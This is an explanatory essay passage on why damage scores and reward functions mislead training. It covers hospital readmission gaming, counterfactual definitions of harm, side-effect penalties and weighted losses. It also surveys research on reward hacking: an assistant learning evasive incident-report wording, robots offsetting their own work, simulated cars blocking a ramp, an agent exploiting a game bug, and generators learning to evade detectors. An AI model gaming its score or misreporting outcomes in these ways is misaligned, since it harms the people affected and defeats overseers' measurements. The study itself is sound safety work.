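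Khera and colleagues dispute the link. They calculated risk-adjusted death rates for each month from 2006 to 2014 and checked whether the trend changed when the government announced the programme or began the penalties. They found no statistically significant change in the trend for deaths after discharge, which had been rising among heart failure patients since 2007, three years before the announcement.

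But their results don't rule out harm. For heart failure, the slope after the announcement was steeper by 0.006 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. Over the 30 months before penalties began, that adds up to 0.18 points, with a range from −0.06 to 0.45. An effect about as large as the one Wadhera and colleagues reported would fit within this range, although the two studies measure it differently. The long decline in deaths in hospital also stalled after the announcement for heart attacks and heart failure, a significant change in slope. The decline resumed once penalties began, which counts against blaming the penalties.

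*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) also reported mixed results from 3,263 hospitals. Mortality increased among white patients with heart failure, but the trends for pneumonia were stable.

All of these studies follow national trends. Atul Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), the published version of his study, instead compares hospitals that had more reason to expect a penalty with those that had less. Gupta predicts each hospital's risk of a penalty from its record in 2006–07, so that recovery from a bad spell just before the programme isn't mistaken for an effect of the penalty. This design better isolates the penalty's effect, though it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

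Gupta finds that hospitals' responses to the penalty account for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and that heart attack mortality went down. In the earlier Penn LDI post, he estimated the reduction in mortality at about 0.45 points within 30 days and 1.3 points within a year, with no meaningful effect for the other two conditions. So the claim that the programme caused deaths is doubtful. But he attributes only about half of the fall in readmissions to better care, and the rest to hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively.

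Selective admission means that the penalised number improved considerably more than the quality of care did. It doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, since some returning patients don't need a bed.

Counting deaths and readmissions together would stop a death from improving a hospital's score. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* tested this on 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals, using deaths in hospital and readmissions within seven days. The estimated variance between hospitals was four times as large for the combined measure as for readmissions alone, so a score based only on readmissions hides much of the difference between hospitals.

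The programme is still running. Readmissions after sepsis will count towards penalties from fiscal year 2030, under a rule summarised in *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) from CMS, the agency that administers Medicare.

### Changing the record

The readmissions formula compares a hospital's readmissions with the number Medicare expects, which depends on the illnesses in its patients' records. A hospital with 22 readmissions against an expected 20 has a ratio of 1.10. If its staff record more of each patient's existing conditions, the expected number might rise to 22, which would lower the ratio to 1.00 without any change in care. Some of this added recording is legitimate, because the old records may have been incomplete. Khera and colleagues found that the average recorded risk of heart failure and pneumonia patients rose between 2006 and 2014, which could reflect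 sicker patients or more thorough coding.

An AI system can affect the record more directly if it writes the notes used to compute its score. Suppose a care home's AI assistant drafts incident reports, and a classifier counts those that describe a fall. "Mrs Jones fell" counts, but "Mrs Jones was found sitting on the floor" may not, though both can be true of the same incident. Training the assistant to lower the count would make the second wording more common, even if the assistant had no concept of concealment, because reports with that wording earn better scores.

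### Fewer people to harm

A system can still lower the score by excluding people if the score is an average per person rather than a total. Suppose that 30 of the 40 residents have 0.2 falls a year each and the other ten, who are frail, have 1.4 each. The total is 6 + 14 = 20, or 0.5 per resident. If the home discharges the frail residents, the total drops to 6 and the average to 0.2, although nobody has become less likely to fall.

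The philosopher R. N. Smart described the extreme version in 1958, in an argument against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. He drew the view from a suggestion by Karl Popper. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent all future suffering, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to do so. A damage score that sums harms would likewise be zero for an empty population, and no populated world could score lower.

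Including death in the score as a harm isn't enough if the score only counts deaths. Everyone now alive will die eventually, and so will their descendants, so destroying humanity today reduces the number of deaths over all time. The designer could count lost years of life instead. The loss to people now alive would then weigh against destroying humanity, but the suffering prevented over a long enough future could still outweigh that loss, unless the score also includes the value of the good lives that the weapon would prevent.

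Simon Knutsson replies differently in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019), arguing that ordinary utilitarianism, which maximises happiness minus suffering, could also require killing everyone if sufficiently happier beings would take their place. If so, Smart's objection gives little reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to the negative kind. This is a fair defence of negative utilitarianism, but it won't reassure a designer, because adding happiness to the score would give the AI a different reason to kill people, which is to replace them with happier beings.

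Popper offered his suggestion as a guide to public policy, alongside other commitments. Few people who want to reduce suffering would accept Smart's conclusion, because they also hold beliefs about killing and consent that rule it out. A training target includes no such limits unless the designer writes them in.

### Harm compared with what?

A count of bad outcomes doesn't show whether a system made anyone worse off. For that we need a comparison. On the usual philosophical definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, state this formally. Suppose someone does x and the outcome is o. The action counterfactually harms a person if there is an alternative x′ that would have led to an outcome o′ with

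u(o) < u(o′)

where u is the person's utility. By this definition, a refusal harms a user who would have been better off with an answer, even though it adds nothing to the damage score.

Beckers and colleagues argue that the definition fails in two kinds of case. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so by the definition the heart attack did him no harm. In the other, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by the definition Batman has harmed him, which seems wrong.

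Their own definition adds a default utility, d, which represents what the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than d and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. Their test of causation can hold other facts fixed, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. With that fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Keeping the golf clubs harms nobody, because Robin had no reason to expect them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters have reason to expect one, but not in much of Europe.

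The choice of default therefore determines which inaction counts as harm. A needless refusal harms users if the default is that they get an answer, but no refusal harms them if the default is that they have no chatbot. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, since people disagree about defaults. That is reasonable for analysing a dispute, but in training, whoever sets the default also decides what the system may leave undone without penalty.

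The choice of default can also change which treatment minimises harm. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery cures the patient, with a utility of 1, but has some chance of causing death, with a utility of 0. If that chance is 10%, surgery has an expected utility of 0.9. When the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so minimising harm selects surgery. When the default is the stable condition that the patient is used to, the medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so minimising harm selects the medication, despite its lower expected utility. The harm measure ignores any benefit above the default, so a system trained to minimise harm is not rewarded for providing it.

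### An objective that ignores what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. They define the harm of an action as the average of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

over what would have happened to the person under the default. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a death rate of 20%, so a score that counts deaths can't separate them. But half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and treatment 1 harms nobody.

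A designer could try to build this difference into the score by counting each death after treatment 2 as 1.5 deaths. Per hundred patients, treatment 1 would then score 20 and treatment 2 would score 30, so the system would choose treatment 1. Suppose a manufacturing change then swaps the effects: treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and otherwise does nothing. The scores are still 20 and 30, so the system still chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful one, and retraining on new data wouldn't change its choice.

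Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as a damage score computed from what happened does. They show that for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective can produce a strictly harmful policy. A policy is strictly harmful if it chooses an action when another would give the user at least as much expected utility with less expected harm.

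The proof assumes that a single agent takes a single action and that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It also needs the default action and at least two others, where the best result of any one is better for the user than the worst result of any other. This excludes patients who would rather die after treatment than survive without it, so the condition is mild.

The theorem proves that a bad change exists, but not that it is likely. It also assumes a fixed objective, whereas a designer who notices such a change can revise the objective. The theorem therefore does not imply that every damage score will produce harmful behaviour in practice.

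As an alternative, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for counterfactual harm from the user's utility. They prove that maximising this quantity is never strictly harmful in any environment, however small the penalty. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, a dose slightly lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by 2%.

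The counterfactuals are hard to obtain because no patient is both treated and untreated, so data on outcomes can't show which of the patients who died would have lived if treated differently. Richens and colleagues assume that the system knows the causal model, and say that a system that doesn't know it can still calculate an upper bound on the harm. An error in the causal model would carry over into the harm estimate, so this method replaces the problem of specifying a score with that of modelling causes correctly.

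Beckers and colleagues also object that if harm means leaving someone worse off than a default action would, the default action itself can never cause harm. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who does so and prescribes a drug that triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction has done no harm by this definition. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition labels some harmless actions harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

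### Baselines, interference and offsetting

Researchers who design penalties for side effects face the same choice of comparison. They want a robot to do its task without disrupting everything else, so they subtract a penalty for the difference between the current state of the world and some baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure the difference by the options that the robot has destroyed. Their penalty is the average, over all possible states s, of

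max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

where R measures how easily the robot could get from one state to another. Suppose that R is 1 if a state is reachable and 0 if not, that every state is reachable from the baseline, and that half of all states contain an intact vase. Breaking the vase then costs 0.5.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, and each of the usual choices can go wrong.

| Baseline | Comparison | Unwanted incentive |
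|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the robot began | Interference: preventing changes that other people make |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the robot had never acted | Offsetting: undoing the robot's own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot does nothing now | No reason to repair damage it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first two with conveyor belts. In one example, the belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot with the starting-state baseline can avoid a penalty by taking the food away. In the other, a vase will fall off the belt and break unless the robot rescues it, which earns a reward. If the baseline is inaction from the start and the penalty covers every departure from it, the robot is penalised for leaving the vase intact, because the vase breaks in the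 baseline world. The robot can avoid this penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

A medical version of the second case would be worse. A system rewarded for curing a patient who would otherwise have died could then let the patient die to remove the penalty for having changed the world.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) propose in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, uses the stepwise baseline. Before each action a, it compares how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals after a with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing, ∅:

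penalty ∝ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ is the value the robot could achieve for goal i. The absolute value penalizes gaining power as much as losing it. In small simulated worlds, a version that used the starting state as its baseline interfered with other people's activities, and a version that used inaction from the start offset its own work. The stepwise version did neither.

Sometimes we want a robot to offset what it has done. Suppose a care robot lowers a bed rail to change the sheets, and the resident will fall out that night unless someone raises the rail again. A penalty that covers effects far enough in the future will count the fall against the robot when it lowers the rail. After that, the stepwise baseline includes the fall, so raising the rail doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, raising it may even add to the penalty, because it changes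 what the robot could do later.

With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. If the designer makes the penalty large enough to prevent all side effects, the robot will leave the rail up and the sheets dirty.

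## Using the score as the training loss itself

Every failure so far has come from a difference between the damage score and true harm. Even a score that measures harm exactly, weights included, can be a poor training loss. A system trained on it may do worse on that same score than one trained on a different loss.

### Choosing an answer and telling cases apart

When a model reads chest X-rays, a false alarm inconveniences a healthy patient, while a missed case of pneumonia can be fatal. If doctors judge a missed case to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the damage score gives missed cases a weight of 99 and false alarms a weight of 1. Many developers would put those weights straight into the training loss.

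The economics working paper *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that training directly on the weighted score can backfire. It treats a classifier as if it first learned to tell cases apart and then chose what to report based on what it had learned. The weights guide that choice correctly, but they can make the classifier learn less about how to tell cases apart.

Suppose that, given everything the model can make out in an X-ray, the chance of pneumonia is q, and the model reports a probability p. The usual loss is −log p if the patient has pneumonia and −log(1 − p) if not. With weights w₁ and w₀ on the two cases, the expected loss is

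−w₁·q·log p − w₀·(1 − q)·log(1 − p)

This is lowest where its slope in p is zero, which means w₁q/p = w₀(1 − q)/(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With equal weights, p = q, so the best report is the true chance. With weights of 99 and 1, the best report is 9.9/(9.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.92 when the true chance is 0.1, and 49.5/(49.5 + 0.5) = 0.99 when the true chance is 0.5.

This exaggeration is right for choosing whether to act. The report reaches 0.5 when q is 0.01, and a doctor who thinks a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act on any chance above 1%. But patients with a 10% chance and patients with a 50% chance get almost the same report, so the loss barely improves when the model learns to tell them apart.

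Suppose the model treats alike a group of patients whose average chance is 30%, but a faint shadow on the X-ray would split them into two equal groups with chances of 10% and 50%. With equal weights, learning to detect the shadow lowers the expected loss from 0.611 to 0.509. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which keep the 99:1 ratio and average 1, the loss falls from 0.067 to 0.059, an improvement about a thirteenth as large.

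Multiplying both weights by 13 wouldn't solve this because, as Autor and colleagues point out, developers would normally offset a larger loss with a lower learning rate. The flattening is also uneven. Among patients whose chance of pneumonia is below 1%, the incentive to make fine distinctions is up to about twice as strong with weights of 1.98 and 0.02 as with equal weights. So models could conceivably learn better from weighted training in some tasks, and an experiment is needed to test this.

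### Weights in training against weights afterwards

Autor and colleagues compared two procedures. One puts the weights in the training loss. The other trains with equal weights and then converts the model's probabilities with the formula above, or its equivalent for more than two classes. They judged both by the weighted loss on test images, the quantity weighted training is supposed to minimise.

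The X-ray task used 91,324 images, each with a single label, either a chest condition or "no finding". The other tasks used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In each comparison below, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. The figures are averages over five training runs. Utility is the average score over test images, where a right answer scores the true class's weight and a wrong answer scores zero.

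| Class with the large weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
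| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss every time than training with them. For pneumonia the loss was 7% lower, and the advantage held in every run and after every pass through the training data. Both procedures reached their best results within the first ten passes, so the gap wasn't due to weighted training needing more time.

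The gains in actual decisions are much smaller. For infiltration, a vague term for hazy patches in the lung, the losses from the two procedures overlap across runs and the utilities are equal. Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) also shows no difference in utility. A probability can improve a lot without changing which class ranks first. The pneumonia figures also depend on few patients. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, and at that rate the test set would contain about 55 cases. Autor and colleagues also report each run at its best point on the test images, which makes both procedures look better than they are.

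Developers still need to use the weights at some stage. When Autor and colleagues trained a model with equal weights and left its probabilities unconverted, it did worse on the weighted loss than the model trained with the weights. In these tasks, applying the weights after training worked better than applying them during training.

It is less certain that flattened incentives are the cause, because weighted training also makes poor use of data. Pneumonia images make up 0.3% of the data and each has 99 times the weight of any other image, so roughly 190 images carry about 23% of the total weight, and their accidental features have an outsized influence. Autor and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that unweighted estimates are statistically more efficient, and reject it because the unconverted model did worse. I don't think that rules it out, because the unconverted model outputs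 q, and the weighted loss penalises it for not outputting p, however accurately it has estimated q.

The effect may also depend on the kind of task. Earlier work by three of the four authors, on the two-class task of deciding between pneumonia and no pneumonia, found effects in the same direction that were statistically significant but economically small. The authors suggest the problem grows with the number of classes.

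Training on the weighted loss produces a model that does worse on that same loss. This failure differs from Goodhart's law because the weighted loss is assumed to be the correct objective rather than a proxy for it, so a better score wouldn't help.

### When to keep the weights out of training

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) examines when it is best to learn first and apply preferences later. It considers predictions of a yes-or-no outcome and models training as a decision about how finely to separate cases. Finer separation lowers the loss but requires more data, more computation and a more complex model. If weighting the loss reduces the benefit of finer separation, weighted training will separate cases less finely.

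If training separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well, it can do harm that no later adjustment repairs. Suppose a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, so a doctor should treat anyone with at least a 1/(1 + 4) = 20% chance of having the disease. Unweighted training sorts 100 patients into 50 with a 5% chance and 50 with a 25% chance. Treating the second group misses 2.5 cases and causes 37.5 false alarms, for a total harm of 4(2.5) + 37.5 = 47.5. Suppose instead that weighted training mixes the patients into two groups of 50 with chances of 12% and 18%. Neither group reaches 20%, so the doctor treats nobody and misses all 15 cases, for a harm of 60. Lowering the cut-off to treat the 18% group would raise the harm to 65.

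Gans proves that under two conditions, unweighted training followed by the best decision rule is at least as good as weighted training for any decision based on the prediction, however bad each kind of error is. If learning requires no resources, the two methods tie, because both separate the cases perfectly. The theorem also means that a hospital can change how it weights the errors without retraining the model. If it decides that a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, not 99, it only has to move the cut-off.

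One condition is that weighting must reduce the value of finer separation at every level of risk. For the loss above, the incentive to separate cases whose chance is near q is

ρ(q) = w₀w₁ / ((1 − q)w₀ + q·w₁)

times as large as with equal weights of 1. This never exceeds 1 as long as neither weight is above 1. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 therefore satisfy the condition, and weights of 1.98 and 0.02 break it for chances below 1%. With weights of 99 and 1, ρ is never below 1, so the model predicts the opposite, that weighted training separates cases more finely. The ratio is 99:1 in all three examples. The scale matters because larger weights make the loss more important relative to the cost of learning, which Gans holds fixed.

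The other condition is that one of the two trained models must be more informative than the other for every decision. This can also fail, because weighted training might separate very low risks better and moderate risks worse, and then the better model depends on the decision. Gans calls the condition a substantive restriction, but argues that it is natural when a single setting, such as the amount of data or the size of the model, governs how much the model learns.

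The theorem supports Autor and colleagues' advice but doesn't directly cover their experiments, because their tasks had many classes and, in the CIFAR tasks, they scaled the weights to average 1, which put the largest weight well above 1. A developer choosing between the two methods would do better to try both than to rely on the theorem or six comparisons.

### When people can't use the probabilities

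The theorem also assumes that someone makes the best possible decision from the model's probabilities without effort. Gans cites an experiment in which radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew the AI's probabilities were reliable. If using a probability takes effort, a less informative tool can be more useful.

In his model, effort is proportional to the information the user has to process, measured in bits. Suppose an unweighted tool improves a doctor's decisions by 10 units and requires 0.5 bits of attention, while a weighted one improves them by 8 units and requires 0.3 bits. The weighted tool gives up 2 units of value to save 0.2 bits, so it is better when the effort of processing one bit is equivalent to losing more than 10 units. Above 20 units per bit, the doctor ignores the unweighted tool, since 10 − 0.5(20)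 = 0, but keeps using the weighted one until the effort reaches about 27 units per bit.

This reversal depends on the doctor seeing each tool's output unchanged. As Gans acknowledges, if the developer can train without weights and then show only "treat" or "don't treat", the doctor gets the simplicity without the loss of information. Autor and colleagues' second procedure already does this, because it ends with a single class. So limited attention supports a simpler display at least as much as it supports weights in training.

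Applying the weights afterwards is harder when the system produces text instead of a probability. A developer could have a chatbot write several answers, estimate each type of harm for each answer, and send the one with the lowest weighted total. This keeps the weights adjustable but takes more time and computing for every question. Gans concludes that training the preferences into the chatbot can be better when there is time to generate only a few answers, and worse when the preferences vary between users or change over time.

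### Gradients through a learned scorer

The X-ray loss compares the model's report with a known diagnosis. Many harms, such as how disturbing a picture is, have no such record, so developers use a reward model or a similar network trained on people's judgements. This network's score cannot be assumed correct, and using it as the training loss gives the learning algorithm detailed information about the score's errors.

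If the system being trained is a network that produces an output x, and the scorer is a network that turns x into a score, the gradient is a product of two parts:

∂D/∂θ = ∂D/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

The factor ∂x/∂θ measures how the output responds to the system's parameters, and ∂D/∂x measures how the score responds to the output. For a picture, ∂D/∂x gives a slope for every colour value of every pixel. Some of those slopes reflect things people care about, such as blood in a photograph. Others come from accidents in the scorer's training, and the algorithm follows both kinds.

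Small, accidental sensitivities in the score can add up to a large change. A 512 by 512 pixel picture in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, the score has a slope of 0.001 in each one (up or down), and the slopes stay constant over small changes. Shifting every number by 0.002 in the direction that lowers the score then reduces it by 786,432 × 0.001 × 0.002 ≈ 1.6. A shift of 0.002 is about half the smallest step in an ordinary image file, so nobody would see a difference. If the shifts were the same size but in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.002, roughly 900 times less. A system that only samples outputs is unlikely to find the combination of shifts that lowers the score this much, but the gradient gives the direction of every shift.

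Attacks on image classifiers work in the same way. A generator's parameters affect every picture it makes, however, so training can't adjust each pixel of each picture separately. We should therefore expect the scorer's errors to show up mostly as features repeated across pictures, such as a texture or colour, rather than as invisible noise.

### Evidence from image generators

Image generators are a good place to look for this, because pictures consist of continuous numbers and the gradient can pass through them. Text consists of separate words, which break the chain, so developers of language models usually use the score as a reward instead (where over-optimisation also occurs). Most of the generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps until a picture appears. *ImageReFL* (2025) gives the standard loss as

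L = −R(picture, prompt)

where R is the output of a network trained on human preferences. A learned damage score would simply replace −R.

In an early demonstration, Clark, Vicol and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise its score from a network that rates the beauty of pictures from 1 to 10 (*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, 2023). Training with the network's gradients was more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning. With 45 prompts, each naming a common animal, the pictures improved at first, then became very similar to one another but still had high ratings.

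The researchers also trained a model on something close to a composite score, a weighted sum of three scorers' outputs with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. These weights are a poor guide to what the researchers valued, because they had to compensate for large differences in the size of the scorers' gradients. The researchers chose them by looking at the resulting pictures. The trained model made more detailed pictures and followed some prompts much better. It almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time. But it sometimes added detail even when the prompt called for a simple style.

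Two of their smaller experiments show how much depends on the scorer. In one, the loss measured how strongly an object detector registered people in pictures of a farmers' market. Most of the original pictures had people in the background, and after training the pictures contained only vegetables, which is the kind of result a designer would want from a damage score. In the other, they asked for pictures of bears, dogs and mice, and trained the generator until a classifier labelled them as cats. The animals kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures, because the classifier relied heavily on texture. In general, a detector loses value as evidence once developers train a system against it, because a clean result may only mean that the system has learned to produce outputs the detector misses.

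Recent papers report the same problem with newer methods. *GARDO* (2025) mentions extreme saturation and visual noise as typical ways for a generator to earn a high score. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on human-preference scores tends to produce recurring styles, colours and layouts. Rewards that a program can check without a learned judge of taste often had worse effects, such as missing or simplified backgrounds, so the gradient through a learned scorer isn't the only cause. If the score leaves out the background, the generator isn't rewarded for preserving it, as with lost mobility on the hospital ward.

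In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) test the comparison with attacks on classifiers more directly. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one preference scorer, HPSv2, and checked the pictures with two others, PickScore and ImageReward. During training they measured the "sharpness" of HPSv2, meaning how far the most damaging tiny change to a picture would lower its score. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so when a tiny change could lower the HPSv2 score more, the other two scores tended to be lower.

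Their main results only partly support their claim that two of the four training methods they tested raised the HPSv2 score while reducing the other scores. On one set of prompts, the method AlignProp raised HPSv2 from 23.57 to 24.93 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, but ImageReward rose from −0.069 to 0.032. Across all four methods and both sets of prompts, PickScore fell in three of eight cases and ImageReward in none. ReFL, the method with the largest gain on HPSv2, also improved both of the other scores. All three scorers are networks trained on human preferences, so they may share some errors, and agreement between them is only weak evidence that people would like the pictures.

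Kim and Sim's remedy is to train on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of each picture, approximated by

r(x − ρ·∇r/‖∇r‖)

where r is the scorer and ρ is now the size of the neighbourhood. They apply a similar small change to the generator's parameters. With this addition, AlignProp's PickScore rose to 21.53. Its HPSv2 score also rose, from 24.93 to 32.02, which is odd if the purpose was to stop the generator from chasing that score. The remedy may simply have made training work better, in which case its success isn't clear evidence that sharp errors were the original problem. The check by human viewers involved only 17 people, and Kim and Sim say themselves that it can't settle the question.

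*Explore or Converge?* (2026) offers a different explanation. A diffusion model determines different features of its output at different stages, and the paper argues that applying the same reward at successive steps encourages shortcuts, such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. This can't be the whole explanation, because Clark and colleagues report collapse for their methods in general, and some of those methods pass the gradient through only the last step. The two explanations would call for different fixes, since a scorer without sharp errors could still cause trouble if the developer applies it at the wrong stages.

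## Experiments on over-optimised scores

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need a held-out measure as well as the score that training improves. Some define a formula as the truth, while others use a larger model, an answer key or human raters. The results can't reveal a harm that this measure misses. In most of the experiments, researchers train on a reward, so higher scores are better.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

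In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test on four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they defined a true reward and one or more faulty versions of it, for a total of nine faulty versions. They trained systems on the faulty versions and measured how the true reward changed as the neural networks got larger. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

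The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell abruptly at a certain network size, when the system switched to a different kind of behaviour.

| Fault in the reward | Cases | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right measures, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong choice of measures | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table probably makes wrong weights look safer than they are, because it covers only changes in network size. For example, it lists as harmless a Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, but when Pan and colleagues trained a system on that reward for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They also labelled some of the trained policies as acceptable or problematic. In two traffic tasks with wrong weights, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were labelled problematic, although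 the table lists only one such traffic reward as harmful. One researcher assigned these labels by comparing the policies with each other, so "problematic" is a relative judgement. The researchers designed the nine faults by hand, so we can't infer from the proportions how often such faults cause harm in practice.

In one traffic task, self-driving cars merge from a ramp onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short commutes, but the faulty reward uses average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger ones learned to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down.

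Suppose 20 cars drive at 30 metres a second, but slow to 27 if another car merges. The average speed of all 21 cars is 27 metres a second if the car merges and 20 × 30/21 ≈ 28.6 if it stays stopped on the ramp. Over an 810-metre stretch, the average trip takes 30 seconds if the car merges. If it waits on the ramp for ten minutes instead, the other 20 cars take 27 seconds each, but the average trip takes at least (20 × 27 + 600)/21 ≈ 54 seconds. A stationary car adds zero to the total speed however long it waits, so a longer wait increases the average trip time without lowering the average speed any further.

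In the COVID task, the system can raise, lower or maintain the level of restrictions each day. The true reward balances health, the economy and political cost, and one faulty version leaves out political cost. Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier, before intensive-care wards filled up. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but strict rules are unpopular when people can't see a reason for them. Giving the system better information by testing more simulated people for the virus had a similar effect. The faulty reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

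Some faulty rewards did no damage. One version of Riverraid rewarded the system for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. (Some systems found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which earned a high reward for survival without any flying.)

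The experiments also support the earlier warning about relying on correlations. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between faulty and true reward over 30 runs of each system, early in training and again when the faulty reward was highest. The correlation was lower in the trained systems but usually still clearly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. It was negative only in the merging task with average speed.

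Developers who test a small system before building a large one may get no warning of an abrupt fall. Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors for bad policies, which measured how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They judged each detector by how often it gave a random problematic policy a higher suspicion score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 88.9%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The detector that did best on the COVID task, with 88.1%, scored only 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks.

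### A fixed model in place of people

No formula gives the true reward for a chatbot's answers, and collecting enough human ratings to draw a full training curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the GPT-3 generation and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

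They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The gold score followed a different curve for each method. Measured from the score of the starting policy, and with constants α and β fitted to the data, the curves are:

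| Method | Gold score | Peak at d = | Back to the starting score at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | 2 times the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | 2.7 times the peak distance |

The last two columns follow from setting the slope, and then the score, to zero. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers per question. The result would be worse than no optimisation only beyond d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers per question. Best-of-n is therefore unlikely to undo all its gains in practice. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

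Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve fits well over most of its range but can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

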